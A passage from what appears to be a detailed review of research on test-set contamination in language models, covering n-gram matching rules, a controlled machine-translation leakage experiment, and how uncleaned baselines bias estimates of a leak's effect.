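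The same is true of any short item, because a single 8-token match exceeds a threshold of 0.12 in every question of up to 66 tokens. For these questions, the longest-match rule flags the same items as the any-match rule with n = 8. The threshold filters out chance matches only in longer questions.

### Whether the rules find leaked items or easy ones

A rule chosen for its large gap may be selecting easy items rather than contaminated ones. Singh and colleagues acknowledge this risk but say their method is only for comparing rules that are already likely to capture contamination. They also think a rule that selects easy items would be unlikely to work across many benchmarks.

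Their own results give this reply some support. On COPA and SIQA, two more tests of common sense, matching flagged up to about half the items, and no rule found a significant gap. If matching always selected easy items, a gap should have appeared there too. SIQA is the better evidence because it has about 1,900 questions, so even with half of them removed, a gap of little more than 3 points would have been significant. COPA has only 100, so even a model with 85% accuracy would have needed a gap of about 10 points.

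The results on PIQA and HellaSwag point the other way. On these tests, Singh and colleagues took the model's answer to be the option whose text it found most probable. They also added the correct option to the question before searching for matches. A match may therefore mean only that the correct option contains a common phrase, which makes that option more probable whether or not the test leaked. They raise this possibility and doubt that all the extra matches are true positives. The same possibility weakens the case for n = 8, because their worked example of what longer n-grams miss comes from PIQA.

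Big Bench Hard combines 23 tasks, from evaluating logical expressions to sorting words, and items within a task tend to share their wording. If the search flagged mostly items from the easier tasks, part of the 25-point gap would come from differences in difficulty between tasks.

One of the paper's examples shows how hard it is to judge a single item. A GSM8K question asks how many wheels are left after someone assembles 57 cars and 73 motorcycles. The longest match in the training data is "cars and 73 motorcycles", which gives a score of 0.115. The two larger Llama models answer correctly and the two smaller ones don't. The researchers think the match is probably a leak that only the larger models could benefit from. But larger models are also better at arithmetic, and the matching phrase doesn't contain the answer.

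The study's two training corpora would allow a stronger check. Some items appear in the Llama corpus but not in Pythia's, so leakage should help only Llama on those items. If Pythia also does better on them than on items missing from both corpora, they are probably easier. This check would work best on benchmarks where Pythia does reasonably well.

Singh and colleagues describe their analyses as "fundamentally correlational" and say that a causal test would require retraining a model without the flagged items. Their gaps are therefore best read as evidence that strict matching missed items on which models do unusually well, though it is still unclear how much of that advantage came from memorisation.

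Their criterion also counts a flag as a false positive if the model saw an exact copy of the question but gained nothing from it. For someone who wants to know whether the item was in the training data, that flag is correct. The approach doesn't work for rules that flag nearly every item or hardly any, because one of the two groups is then too small to give a reliable score.

### Later work on newer data

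Some later papers report an estimated performance gain without measuring one. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, searched the web for 513 MMLU questions and flagged 13.8% of them. They estimated the gain for six newer models as accuracy × flagged share × 0.4 and credited the formula to ConTAM, which doesn't contain the 0.4 constant. At their average accuracy of 74%, this amounts to assuming that models score about 30 points higher on flagged items than on clean ones. Their estimate of 4 points follows from that assumption, so it doesn't test the matching rule.

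*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports how much scores changed when flagged items were removed. The any-match rule with n = 13 flagged 175 of 450 logic questions (38.9%), because the test and part of the training data came from the same pool of problems. The team's original script had checked the other sources but not this one. Removing the flagged items changed individual models' scores by 0.7 to 22.2 points. With 38.9% of items flagged, the largest change implies a 57-point gap between that model's scores on flagged and clean items. The researchers see the uneven changes as a sign that some models memorised more than others, though models can also differ in how much they benefit from easy questions.

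In *What Should We Remove?*, Xin (2026) checked the rules against human judgement, which avoids the problem of easy items. Two reviewers labelled 594 pairs of mathematics problems, each with one training problem and one test problem, without knowing which rules had flagged a pair. They agreed on 89.4% of the labels, and a third review settled the rest. Xin calculated each rule's precision, the share of its flagged pairs that were leaks, and its recall, the share of the confirmed leaks that it flagged.

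On the pairs set aside for the final check, exact matching had 100% precision but only 7% recall. Adding looser text matching, mainly a rule requiring at least half the 13-grams to match, raised recall to 30% and lowered precision to 70%. On the pairs used for calibration, the same combination had just 18% precision. A rule that works well on one collection of problems can evidently do badly on another, even within mathematics. The recall figures are probably too high, because they cover only pairs that at least one of Xin's search methods found.

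Many of the false positives were problems built on the same template with different numbers. Whether these count as leaks depends on the definition. In another study, *SoftMatcha 2*, Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues (2026) built a search tool that allows inserted, deleted and substituted words, and ran it on 2,564 items from seven benchmarks. Exact matching flagged 338 items, and the flexible search added 36. The researchers read all 36 and judged 29 to be contaminated, a precision of 81%.

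But 11 of those 29 were templates with changed numbers. For example, one test item asks for the larger of two numbers with a sum of 25 and a difference of 11, and the training text has the same problem with 139 and 19, followed by a solution. Xin would not count a change of numbers alone as a leak. By that standard, only 18 of the 36 extra items are leaks, a precision of 50%. Either kind of match could plausibly inflate scores, but a model that has seen only the template still has to work out the new answer.

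Some misses have causes other than the threshold. The first version of the search tool for *Olmo 3* failed on two reading tests, SQuAD and DROP, one because of a preprocessing error and the other because short questions came attached to long passages. The developers fixed this by matching questions, answers and passages separately. They also found that multiple-choice items must be matched on the full text of the answer, because the letter A or B alone matches almost anything.

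A further check on each match can remove many false positives. In Xin's study, a procedure that passed uncertain pairs to a language model reached a precision and recall of about 98% on the final set. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, Nvidia used a broad search to shortlist pairs and then a similar language-model judge to check them. The judge rated only about 3% of the pairs it examined as severe contamination, so flagging the whole shortlist would have produced almost entirely false alarms by Nvidia's standard.

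False positives do more harm when removing test items than when removing training items. In Xin's data, the text-matching rule removed 1,021 of about 1.67 million training problems, so even several hundred mistakes would barely reduce the training data. But the AIME version Xin used, a mathematics competition, has only 30 problems, so wrongly removing one loses 3.3% of the test. It therefore makes sense to search a test set with short n-grams and a low threshold, then compare each flagged item with the text it matched before dropping it. One person can check 100 flagged items by hand.

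## A translation experiment that removed about a tenth of its test items first

Kocyigit and colleagues checked their baseline for earlier leaks, which most experiments on leaks don't do. They also measured how much different kinds of leak raise a score, so readers can use their results to work out how much the check mattered. They first released the study in January 2025 and published it with the same abstract at the machine-learning conference ICML that July.

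### One baseline and many branches

The researchers assembled 325 billion tokens of training text. About 60% was English, 35% was in eight other languages, ranging from 56 billion tokens of Russian to 1.4 billion of Hebrew, and 5% was parallel data, meaning sentences paired with their translations. They trained a model with 1 billion parameters and another with 8 billion on this text.

Their main test was WMT'23, the test set from the 2023 Conference on Machine Translation. They used ten language pairs: English into German, Russian, Czech, Ukrainian and Hebrew; German, Russian, Ukrainian and Hebrew into English; and Czech into Ukrainian. They also tested translation into English from Acehnese, Wolof and Yoruba, using FLORES, a collection of wiki sentences with translations in many languages. They deliberately kept these three languages out of the training data.

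Before training the baseline models, they searched the training data for eight-token runs from each test item and applied the longest-match rule. They did this separately for the source (the sentence to translate) and the target (the reference translation), and dropped the item if the longest match covered more than 70% of the tokens on either side.

Next they put the remaining test items into the training data on purpose, varying three things:

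- **Form.** The model saw the source and target together, laid out exactly as in the test, or only the source, or only the target.
- **Timing.** The items went in after 30%, 60% or 90% of training, or at random points between 30% and 90%.
- **Copies.** The model saw each item 1, 10 or 100 times.

With some extra variants, this made 42 conditions for each model size. Training a new model from scratch for each would have taken too much compute, so the researchers branched from checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training. For a leak 90% of the way through training, they loaded the baseline's checkpoint from that point and trained it to the end again, replacing a few of the original texts with test items (less than 5% of any batch). This branch repeats only the last 10% of training. A branch from 60% repeats 40%, and a branch for an early or spread-out leak repeats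 70%. Branching cut the total training compute by 53.6%.

The branch and the baseline also start from identical weights and train on nearly the same text in the same order, so less of the difference between their final scores is due to chance.

### What "around 10%" consisted of

Kocyigit and colleagues say that their search flagged around 10% of the test items. Their counts for the two test sets are very different:

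| Test set | Items before | Removed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMT'23 | 10,172 | 681 | 6.7% |
| FLORES | 3,036 | 900 | 29.6% |
| Together | 13,208 | 1,581 | 12.0% |

They also removed 162 items from WMT'24, the next year's test, which they used as a control.

The FLORES count probably overstates how much text had leaked. According to *The FLORES-101 Evaluation Benchmark for Low-Resource and Multilingual Machine Translation* (2021), the benchmark's sentences come from Wikinews, Wikijunior and Wikivoyage and are the same in every language. All three pairs in the experiment translate into English, and the training data had little or no text in the source languages that could match. Both numbers in the count are divisible by three, so the search most likely found 300 of the 1,012 English sentences and counted each one three times.

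Most of the items removed from WMT'23 matched on one side only, which is unsurprising given how the organisers built the test. According to *Findings of the 2023 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT23)* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2023), they took source texts from places including online news, the social network Mastodon and Amazon reviews, and paid professionals to translate them. They looked for recent text to avoid leaks, but the reviews dated from 2015 to 2019 and were already in a public dataset. A web corpus could easily contain such a review without its new Czech translation. The organisers reused English texts for several target languages, so one leaked review can lead to removals from several language pairs.

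The 6.7% is a share of 10,172 items, but the official sizes of the ten pairs add up to 16,878, and Kocyigit and colleagues don't explain the difference. If the search covered the whole official test and removed only 681 items, the share would be 4.0%.

A small group of items matched on both sides. The researchers found that these were generally simple sentences that occur often on the internet, such as "I give this book 10 stars!", a pointer to a privacy policy and a journalist's contact line. The search looked for each side separately, so an English page and an unrelated Czech page are enough to produce a match, and the model may never have seen the two sentences as a pair. In the contact line, the email address makes up much of the sentence and is the same in both languages.

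Short sentences are also easy to flag under this rule, because one chance match of eight tokens covers more than 70% of any sentence of up to 11 tokens. Long items are much harder to flag. For English and German, the WMT organisers released whole paragraphs, averaging between three and four sentences when English was the source. If one of those sentences leaked word for word, the paragraph would usually still count as clean.

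### How much the inserted pairs raised the scores

The table shows the average change in BLEU over the ten WMT'23 language pairs when the test items were added 90% of the way through training. The averages are calculated from the scores Kocyigit and colleagues list for each pair.

| Inserted text | 1 copy | 10 copies | 100 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B model, source only | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.5 |
| 8B model, target only | −0.1 | +0.7 | +1.4 |
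| 8B model, full pair | +2.3 | +8.7 | +16.0 |
| 1B model, full pair | +1.1 | +3.7 | +5.8 |

The 8B baseline, for instance, scored 30.95 from English into German. The 8B model scored 47.55 with 100 copies of each full pair, 31.09 with the source alone and 33.13 with the target alone. The 1B model went from 21.71 to 28.70 with full pairs.

Across all conditions, full pairs raised the 8B model's score by up to 30 points. The average increase was 2.5 times as large as the 1B model's. The 1B model gained at most about 9 points according to the paper, or around 8 according to Kocyigit and colleagues' summary on the conference website. Scores on MetricX, a learned measure of translation quality, showed a broadly similar pattern.

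The effect also depended on when the leak occurred. Early leaks produced the highest peaks, but the effect faded. In German-to-English translation, with 100 copies, a peak of about 70 BLEU fell to about 40 over the next 100,000 training steps. Late leaks produced a lower peak but a larger effect at the end of training. Copies spread throughout training had the largest final effect. This is also the most realistic case, because developers usually shuffle their data.

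Layout also affected scores. In extra runs with one late copy, the researchers inserted the source and target as two separate texts, without the test's layout. This inflated scores more than inserting the target alone but less than inserting the full pair, and the effect was larger when the two texts were in the same batch. A leaked test on the web may well be stored as two separate files, so the full-pair results are closer to a worst case than to a typical leak.

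The factor of 2.5 may also partly reflect how long the two models trained relative to their size. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025) found that a model can forget even 144 exposures if it trains on more than five times the "Chinchilla" amount of data, a rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter. With 325 billion tokens, the 1B model had about 16 times that amount and the 8B model only twice. Kocyigit and colleagues acknowledge that this was probably too much data for the smaller model, but they wanted to train both on the same data. Their result therefore compares model sizes at equal data, and a 1B model trained for a shorter time might have kept more of what it memorised.

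### How much of the gain was real improvement

Test items are also good translations, so a model might learn to translate better from them. To check for this, the researchers tested every model on WMT'24, which they had not inserted. A gain on WMT'24 can't come from memorising the WMT'23 items.

Adding 100 copies of the WMT'23 pairs raised the 8B model's English-to-German score on WMT'24 by 2.1 points, from 24.01 to 26.14, compared with a gain of 16.6 points on the leaked test. The next table shows average gains, again for late insertion into the 8B model, across four language pairs with scores on both tests (English into German, Russian and Ukrainian, and Czech into Ukrainian).

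| Copies of each full pair | Gain on WMT'23 | Gain on WMT'24 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 8.8 | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| 100 | 16.0 | 2.7 | 13.3 |

Most of the gain from 100 copies is inflation, but two thirds of the gain from one copy also appears on WMT'24, which didn't leak. For English to Russian, the gain was larger on WMT'24 than on the leaked test (2.2 points against 1.6). The inserted pairs may have helped partly by teaching the model the layout of the test. Without WMT'24 as a control, the experiment would have put the inflation from a single copy at about three times its likely size.

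The researchers point out that the comparison isn't exact. The baseline scores lower on WMT'24, and a BLEU point doesn't represent the same difference in quality at every score level. But that is unlikely to explain a 13-point gap.

### One-sided leaks and languages the models didn't know

Kocyigit and colleagues conclude that leaking only the source or only the target has little effect, and that more copies don't increase it. Their figures support this for the source. But the 8B model's late-insertion scores suggest that leaking the target has a small effect that grows with the number of copies. With 100 copies, scores improved on all ten pairs, by between 0.1 and 3.4 points. On the four pairs with a control, the average gain was 1.3 points on WMT'23 and 0.4 on WMT'24.

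Later work gives more reason to be careful with the target side. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Flores Bloomz Wrong*, studied Bloomz, a model whose developers had fine-tuned it on FLORES. Bloomz scored between 40 and 90 BLEU on FLORES when translating into eight languages, but close to zero on two other tests when translating from English into three of those languages, so it was reciting the FLORES translations. It could often recite them even when the source sentence was paraphrased.

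Tan and colleagues then fine-tuned a Llama model on FLORES pairs that all had English on one side. Its scores rose by up to 16 points on most of the other language pairs, which it had never seen in training. They attribute this to memorised target text. They had deliberately made the model memorise the items heavily, so the size of the effect is little evidence of what happens in ordinary pre-training.

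The two studies are compatible. In the target-only condition, the model was trained on a sentence but never as a translation, so a source sentence does little to trigger recall of it. The Llama model had learned each sentence as a translation, and the same sentence in a third language was enough to make the model recall it. A search can therefore understate a leak. If a training corpus contains an English FLORES sentence next to its French translation, a search for the Yoruba–English item finds only the English side and reports a one-sided match, even though a full pair leaked. The kind of recall seen in the Llama model is not universal, though. *Cultivar* (2026), which tests recent models on localised versions of FLORES sentences, reports no direct evidence that they had memorised the exact text.

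Inserting the test items barely changed the scores for Acehnese, Wolof and Yoruba. The 8B baseline scored 0.1, 1.5 and 1.4 BLEU, and the model trained on 100 copies of each full pair scored 0.7, 1.8 and 1.3. Even immediately after the insertion, scores rose by no more than 3 points. Both models had been trained on plenty of English, the target language, but a model has to be able to process the source sentence to retrieve the matching English one. Kocyigit and colleagues limit this conclusion to models of the sizes they trained. The Bloomz results support that caution, because Bloomz had no training in Ewe or Maori but scored above 10 BLEU from both into a few other languages.

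### What the removal probably did to the baseline

Given these results, most of the removal looks unnecessary. Of the 1,581 dropped items, 900 (57%) were in the three languages where even 100 deliberate copies had no effect. Most of the others matched on one side only, a kind of leak that inflated scores little or not at all.

Kocyigit and colleagues don't report a baseline score on the uncut test set, so the full-minus-clean gap is unknown. The gap formula gives a rough estimate of the part due to memorisation. Suppose all 681 WMT'23 items had leaked on the target side, 100 times each. At the experiment's average effect, the 8B model would have gained about 1.4 points on them, inflating its full score by 0.067 × 1.4, or about 0.1 points. If they had all leaked as full pairs in the test's own layout, 100 times each, the inflation would have been 0.067 × 16, or 1.1 points. The second case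 is far more extreme than anything the search found.

The other part of the gap, the difference in difficulty, could be larger. If the removed sentences were mostly stock phrases that any translation model gets right, dropping them would lower the baseline even if the model had memorised none of them. If the removed items scored 30 BLEU points higher than the remaining ones, the baseline would fall by about 2 points.

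*Data Contamination in Neural Hieroglyphic Translation* (Toutou, Harb and Basta, 2026) reports tests of five models that translate Egyptian hieroglyphs into German. Of the 50 test items, 16 had a German translation that also appeared in the training data. The models scored 29 to 47 points higher on those 16 than on the other 34. Removing the 16 items lowered the overall scores by 6.1 to 9.5 points, for example from 37.0 to 30.9 for the model that earlier researchers had released.

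Toutou and colleagues attribute the difference to memorisation, but their comparison can't separate this from proper learning. Of the 16 items, 13 were stock medical instructions such as "Werde getrunken" ("be drunk"), which someone who had properly learned these formulas would also translate correctly. With 50 items, the margins of error are also wide. The results do show that short phrases affect BLEU less than their share of the items. For the released model, multiplying 32% of the items by a difference of 29.4 points gives an expected gap of 9.4 points, but the actual gap was 6.1, largely because short phrases contain few n-grams. The stock sentences that Kocyigit and colleagues removed were often short as well, so these sentences probably affected the baseline less than estimated above.

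The researchers could have found out without extra training by having the finished baseline translate the 1,581 removed items and reporting the score with and without them. Because they left out the full-test score, their baseline can't be compared with published WMT'23 scores, which cover all the items.

### Why the cut-off was 70%

The share of removed items also depends on the threshold, which the researchers adopted from Google's PaLM team "for practical reasons". Items with half of their text in the training data fell below it, so they stayed in the test and the baseline. The researchers note that most of the overlap in WMT'23 was partial and that its effect on scores is still an open question.

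A lower threshold would have removed more items. In the earlier comparison of matching rules, which Kocyigit co-led, Singh and colleagues found that the longest-match rule worked best at thresholds between 0.05 and 0.23. But those thresholds come from other kinds of test and would be drastic for single sentences. At 0.23, one eight-token match would flag any sentence of up to 34 tokens. FLORES sentences average about 20 words, so most of those that share an eight-token phrase with the training data would be removed. Removing them seems unlikely to have improved the test, since one-sided matches mattered so little in the experiment.

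A better rule for translation, which nobody has yet tested, would treat the source and the target differently. It could flag an item when both occur in the same document, or when the target occurs next to a translation into any language, and keep items that match only on the source. The experiment's results support keeping the source-only matches, and Tan and colleagues' results are a reason to look at targets more closely.

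### What the cleaning still secures

The researchers couldn't have known beforehand that the existing leaks were mostly harmless. If the whole Czech test had been in the training data with its translations, the inserted copies would have seemed to add little. The search ruled out verbatim leaks on that scale, and it provided more of the benefit than deleting the items did.

Removal also keeps the count of copies accurate. Without it, an item already in the corpus as a full pair would appear twice in the one-copy condition and once in the baseline's training data. This hardly matters when the effect is 16 points, but it could matter with a single copy, where the average gain was 2.3 points before any correction for real improvement.

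Removal also has smaller drawbacks here than in a report on a model's ability, because every branch and its baseline translated the same remaining items. The results apply only to sentences that weren't already on the web, and a leak might affect stock phrases differently, but this restriction is narrow.

A bigger uncertainty comes from the training runs. The researchers used one random initialisation for each model size and one order of the training data. They also found that scores for a single language pair varied between checkpoints, so they focused on averages and general trends. The source-only runs give an idea of how large this variation is. If seeing the source alone has no effect, they should score the same as the baseline, but the 8B model's late-insertion scores differed from it by −1.9 to +1.1 points across the ten pairs. Several of the one-copy gains from full pairs are not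 much bigger than that, and the gain for Ukrainian to English is only 0.7 points.

Averaging over ten pairs reduces this noise, but less than ten separate experiments would, because all ten scores come from the same model. The effect of 10 or 100 copies is too large to be due to chance. Measuring the effect of a single copy reliably would require repeating the baseline and its branches with new seeds, and each new baseline means training on all 325 billion tokens again.

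## Controlled experiments that skipped the cleaning step

When Kocyigit and colleagues compared their translation experiment with earlier work, they marked four studies as not checking whether the training data already overlapped with the test, though their text names only three of them. How much this omission distorts the measured effect of a leak depends on how many items had already leaked and how further exposure affects them.

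### How an uncleaned baseline distorts the result

Let p be the share of test items that were already in the training data, and g the number of points by which a leak raises accuracy on the items it affects. Assume for now that seeing an item again adds nothing. The baseline is then p × g too high. Once the researchers insert the whole test, every item has leaked, and the model scores g points more than a clean model would. The experiment therefore measures

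g − p × g = (1 − p) × g

Suppose a clean model would get 400 of 1,000 test items right, a leak raises accuracy on the leaked items by g = 20 points, and a share p = 0.1 of the items has already leaked. Those 100 items add 20 right answers, so the baseline is 42% instead of 40%. After the insertion, the model gets 600 items right, or 60%, so the measured effect is 18 points instead of 20. Under this assumption, the experiment always underestimates the effect by a share p, whatever the size of g.

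Repeats may add something, however. If the inserted copies raise accuracy on the already leaked items by a further a points, then

measured effect = (1 − p) × g + p × a

The table shows the measured effect in points when a leak is worth 20 points on a clean item.

| Further gain on already leaked items (a) | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 10 | 2 |
| 10 | 19 | 15 | 11 |
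| 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 40 | 22 | 30 | 38 |

If the earlier leak was also worth 20 points, the baseline is 2, 10 or 18 points too high in the three columns, whatever the value of a. An experiment can therefore measure the effect correctly from a wrong baseline, as in the third row. In the last row, memorisation sets in only after many copies, so the stray and inserted copies have a larger effect together than separately. The top right corner is the most misleading case. Because nearly the whole test had already leaked, the inserted copies change almost nothing, and the researchers may conclude that leaks are harmless.

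Accidental leaks probably raise scores less than deliberate ones in most cases. If the stray copies add 5 points and the inserted copies bring the total gain to 20, then a is 15. With p = 0.1, the baseline is half a point too high and the measured effect is 19.5 points.

If the researchers saved both models' answers, they can still correct the result after a later search for leaked items, because the difference between the models' scores on the unflagged items is g.

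### What the four studies did

The earliest study is the least likely to be affected by existing leaks. In *Data Contamination*, Magar and Schwartz (2022) trained two sizes of BERT, a model that learns by filling in masked words, on 60 to 600 million tokens of English Wikipedia mixed with labelled test items. Their main test was SST-5, in which a model rates sentences from film reviews on a five-point scale. They inserted 1,000 test items with their labels, held out another 1,000, then fine-tuned the model on ordinary training examples. With 200 copies of each inserted item, accuracy was almost 40 points higher on the inserted items than on the held-out ones. With 100 copies and 600 million tokens of Wikipedia, the smaller model still recalled some of the labels, but its advantage on the test itself was less than 1 point.

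Magar and Schwartz report no search for existing overlap, so the charge that they skipped the cleaning step is literally true. They divided the items at random, so any earlier leak would affect both halves about equally. Random division alone wouldn't prevent the bias, because the inserted copies could still have less effect on items that had already leaked. Their choice of corpus gives better protection, because Wikipedia is unlikely to contain many film-review sentences followed by their SST-5 ratings, so p was probably close to zero.

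The charge is only partly fair to Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models*. They trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model from scratch on 3.3 billion tokens from the Pile, a public text collection, and later a 774-million-parameter model on 19.8 billion. (Kocyigit and colleagues list the token counts as 20 and 60 billion.) In one condition they inserted only the text of the test items into the training data, and in another they also included the test's prompt and the correct answer. On SQuAD, a reading test scored from 0 to 100 by word overlap with the reference answer, the small model's score rose from 9.07 to 9.78 with the text alone and to 11.45 with the prompt and answers. On MMLU it rose from 22.87% to 23.13%, but this is weak evidence of an effect because both scores are below the 25% expected from guessing among four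 options.

On three of the four tests, scores rose at first as the number of copies increased, began to fall at around 10 copies, and in some cases were below the baseline at 20. Adding copies of an item that has already leaked many times can therefore lower the score.

Jiang and colleagues used a model trained on the unfiltered corpus as the baseline for their insertion experiment. They looked for existing overlap in separate experiments. They deleted documents that matched test items under several rules, retrained the model, and found no consistent change in the scores. They also split the test items by how much of their text occurred in the corpus.

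For SQuAD, that overlap was large. Even the items they labelled clean had, on average, 67% of their tokens in runs shared with the training data, probably because SQuAD takes its passages from Wikipedia, which the Pile includes. Inserting the passages again added little, more likely because passages without answers are of little use to a model this small. The baseline model had already been trained on many of the passages, which could also explain the result, but deleting matching documents didn't consistently lower the scores either.

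The effects in the other two studies are far larger. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Make Your LLM an Evaluation Benchmark Cheater*, took four public models with 1.3 to 7 billion parameters and trained them further on benchmark data. The results for Llama 2 7B on MMLU show what each kind of data added:

| Further training on | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 42.95% |
| MMLU's training questions | 51.61% |
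| Training questions of all the benchmarks | 52.15% |
| The same, in the format of the tests | 56.04% |
| The same, plus the test questions | 96.34% |

The first 13 points of the 53-point rise came from practice on similar questions and from learning the format, and the last 40 came from the test items themselves. With all of this data, the 1.3-billion-parameter phi-1.5 scored 75% on MMLU, while the original 65-billion-parameter Llama scored 64.5%.

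Zhou and colleagues chose models whose developers had described the training data or analysed contamination, and they advise others to check for overlap. But they removed no items before measuring their baselines, so the criticism is fair. The omission hardly affects their conclusion, though. Meta had found that more than 10% of MMLU's items were highly contaminated in Llama 2's training data. If the model answered a tenth of the test correctly from memory, its accuracy on the rest would be (42.95 − 10) ÷ 0.9 = 36.6%, so the 42.95% baseline would be about 6 points too high. Even in this case, which is close to the worst, the effect would be enormous. Singh and colleagues list gaps of 1 to 1.8 points for the same model, which suggest a much smaller error.

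*Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gives the figure for Llama 2's contamination in its introduction but uses the model's ordinary MMLU score as the baseline. The researchers wanted to show that paraphrased test items can pass through text-matching filters and still inflate scores. They fine-tuned Llama 2 on reworded MMLU questions for 16 passes through the set. The 7B model rose from 45.3% to 88.5%, or to 82.0% when they also reworded the answer options. On the school mathematics test GSM8K, it rose from 14.6% to 86.7%.

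The criticism also applies here, but other features of the comparison matter at least as much. On MMLU and GSM8K, Yang and colleagues gave the original model five worked examples in the prompt and the fine-tuned model none, so the two scores come from different versions of the test. Their baseline is also 2.3 points higher than the one Zhou and colleagues measured for the same model on the same test, again with five examples. So ordinary differences in how two teams run a test can shift a baseline by as much as leaking a tenth of the items would.

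### Why researchers skip the search, and when they can

The most common obstacle is closed training data. Palavalli and colleagues, who trained GPT-2 Large further on altered versions of test items, note that OpenAI never released the model's original training text, so the model may already be contaminated. They therefore call their measured effects a lower bound. This is correct if the inserted copies raise scores less on leaked items than on clean ones, as in the first two rows of the bias table, but not if they raise them more.

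Some of these experiments skipped the cleaning step even though the training data was available. GPT-Neo and OpenLLaMA, two of the models in Zhou and colleagues' study, were trained on public corpora. Magar and Schwartz, and Jiang and colleagues, trained their models from scratch, so they also had the text.

Cost is a good reason to skip cleaning when the corpus is large and nobody has indexed it, but not when the corpus has only a few billion tokens. Public indexes have also weakened this reason for some large corpora. *Gaperon*, for example, used an existing search tool to look up MMLU questions in the training data of OLMo 2, another team's model.

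Researchers may also expect the bias to be too small to matter, which is correct for a 40-point effect and a leak of a tenth of the items. The same leak could matter when measuring the effect of a single inserted copy, which raised scores by an average of only 2.3 BLEU points in the larger model of the translation experiment. Without a search, researchers also need some other reason to believe that p is small, such as a corpus that is unlikely to contain the test.

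Another argument for skipping the cleaning step is that the baseline and the contaminated model share the same earlier leak, but the leak cancels exactly only if the inserted copies help leaked items as much as clean ones. That condition is hard to meet when the metric is accuracy, because a model can't improve on an item it already answers correctly every time. The argument works better for comparing two kinds of insertion, such as text with and without answers. Both effects are measured against the same baseline, so an error in it drops out of the difference between them, although previously leaked items can still make that difference smaller.

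In *When Benchmarks Leak*, Chai, Yu and Sakuma (2026) object to removing leaked items because a filtered test is no longer comparable with the original. This matters little when both models answer the same remaining items, as in the translation experiment.

### Insertion experiments from late 2025 and 2026

Some recent experiments started from a clean baseline. *Hubble* deleted matching documents before training, and Singh built *LeakScale* from private facts that no corpus could contain. Three others inserted existing test items without first searching the training corpus for them.

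In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) studied MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems with written solutions. MATH requires a model to write out a solution, whereas most earlier experiments used tests in which a model only picks an option or a label. The researchers trained models with 34 to 344 million parameters from scratch on educational web text, adding between 0 and 3,162 copies of the whole test. Each copy replaced an equal amount of ordinary text, so the total amount of training text stayed constant.

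Accuracy stayed near the baseline with up to 10 copies of the test in the training data, then jumped to its ceiling at around 100. One copy is about 1.4 million tokens, so 100 copies made up roughly a fifth of the smallest model's training data but only 2% of the largest model's. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, accuracy fell to almost zero, so the models had memorised the solutions without learning the mathematics.

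Schaeffer and colleagues call the corpus without added copies uncontaminated but report no search for MATH problems in it. This makes little difference to accuracy, because a leak can't inflate a baseline by more than the baseline itself, and the models without inserted copies solved almost nothing. The number of copies is less certain, because a problem already on the web would appear more often than the researchers assume. The jump between 10 and 100 copies also shows that repeats can add far more than the first exposures, as in the last row of the bias table.

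A faulty scoring program was a greater threat to their results. The widely used program they started with marked only about 70% of MATH's own reference solutions correct. They found the error by scoring those solutions, and worked with the program's developers to fix it.

The *Gaperon* experiment, run at the French research institute Inria, used much larger models, trained on French and English, with 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters. The team also made a second version of each model, adding the test sets of popular benchmarks in the last stage of training. The ordinary versions were trained on many benchmarks' training questions, but not deliberately on their test questions. On MMLU, the leak raised the 8B model's score from 52.0% to 64.9% and the 24B model's from 52.2% to 79.8%. The smallest model's average over seven tests rose by only 0.4 points.

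Some of the improvement wasn't recall of test items. On CareQA, a medical test the team had left out of the training data, the 8B model rose from 39.4% to as much as 56.3%. Adding more test data also helped less and less. In some runs, the 8B model went through the leaked tests several hundred times without reaching perfect scores.

This team deliberately left its baseline uncleaned. It saw no clear advantage in cleaning because it planned to compare its models with ones trained on undisclosed data and with open ones whose developers hadn't cleaned their data extensively. The overlap could be considerable, since the team found 24% of MMLU's questions word for word in OLMo 2's training data. If the same share had leaked into its own corpus and repeating those questions added nothing, the 8B model's gain of 12.8 points would imply a true effect of 12.8 ÷ 0.76, or about 17 points.

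The team's results make that unlikely. The ordinary 8B model scored 6.5 points higher on the questions found in OLMo 2's data than on the others. If those questions had leaked into its training data and repeats added nothing, the deliberate leak would have helped only the other questions, and the gap would have shrunk. Instead it grew to 8.5 points. The researchers suggest that the model memorised those questions more easily because it had already been trained on them. However, a change of 2 points could be partly chance, and a question's presence in OLMo 2's data doesn't prove that it was in the 8B model's.

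Chai and colleagues leaked test items during fine-tuning to test a method for suppressing memorised answers. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on general instructions plus leaked items, and another on the same number of examples with no leaked items. The second copy is a clean baseline for the fine-tuning stage only, because both copies started from the same public model, which may already have seen the items. The researchers acknowledge that a strictly clean model is often unavailable, but their method needs only a reference model with less exposure to the test.

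The table gives the results for Mistral 7B when each leaked item appeared three times. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

| Test items | Without the leak | With the leak | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, leaked items | 45.1% | 89.2% | 44.1 points |
| MMLU, other items | 40.6% | 47.5% | 6.9 points |
| TruthfulQA, leaked items | 28.7% | 97.6% | 68.9 points |
| TruthfulQA, other items | 26.9% | 86.1% | 59.2 points |

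On MMLU, most of the gain came from having seen the particular questions. On TruthfulQA, the model improved almost as much on questions that had not been leaked, so memorising items accounts for about 10 of the 69 points gained. The model had probably learned what kind of answer scores well on the test. Holding back part of the test separated this effect from memorisation, which searching the pre-training data for leaked questions would not have done.

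## What model developers found when they compared full and clean test sets

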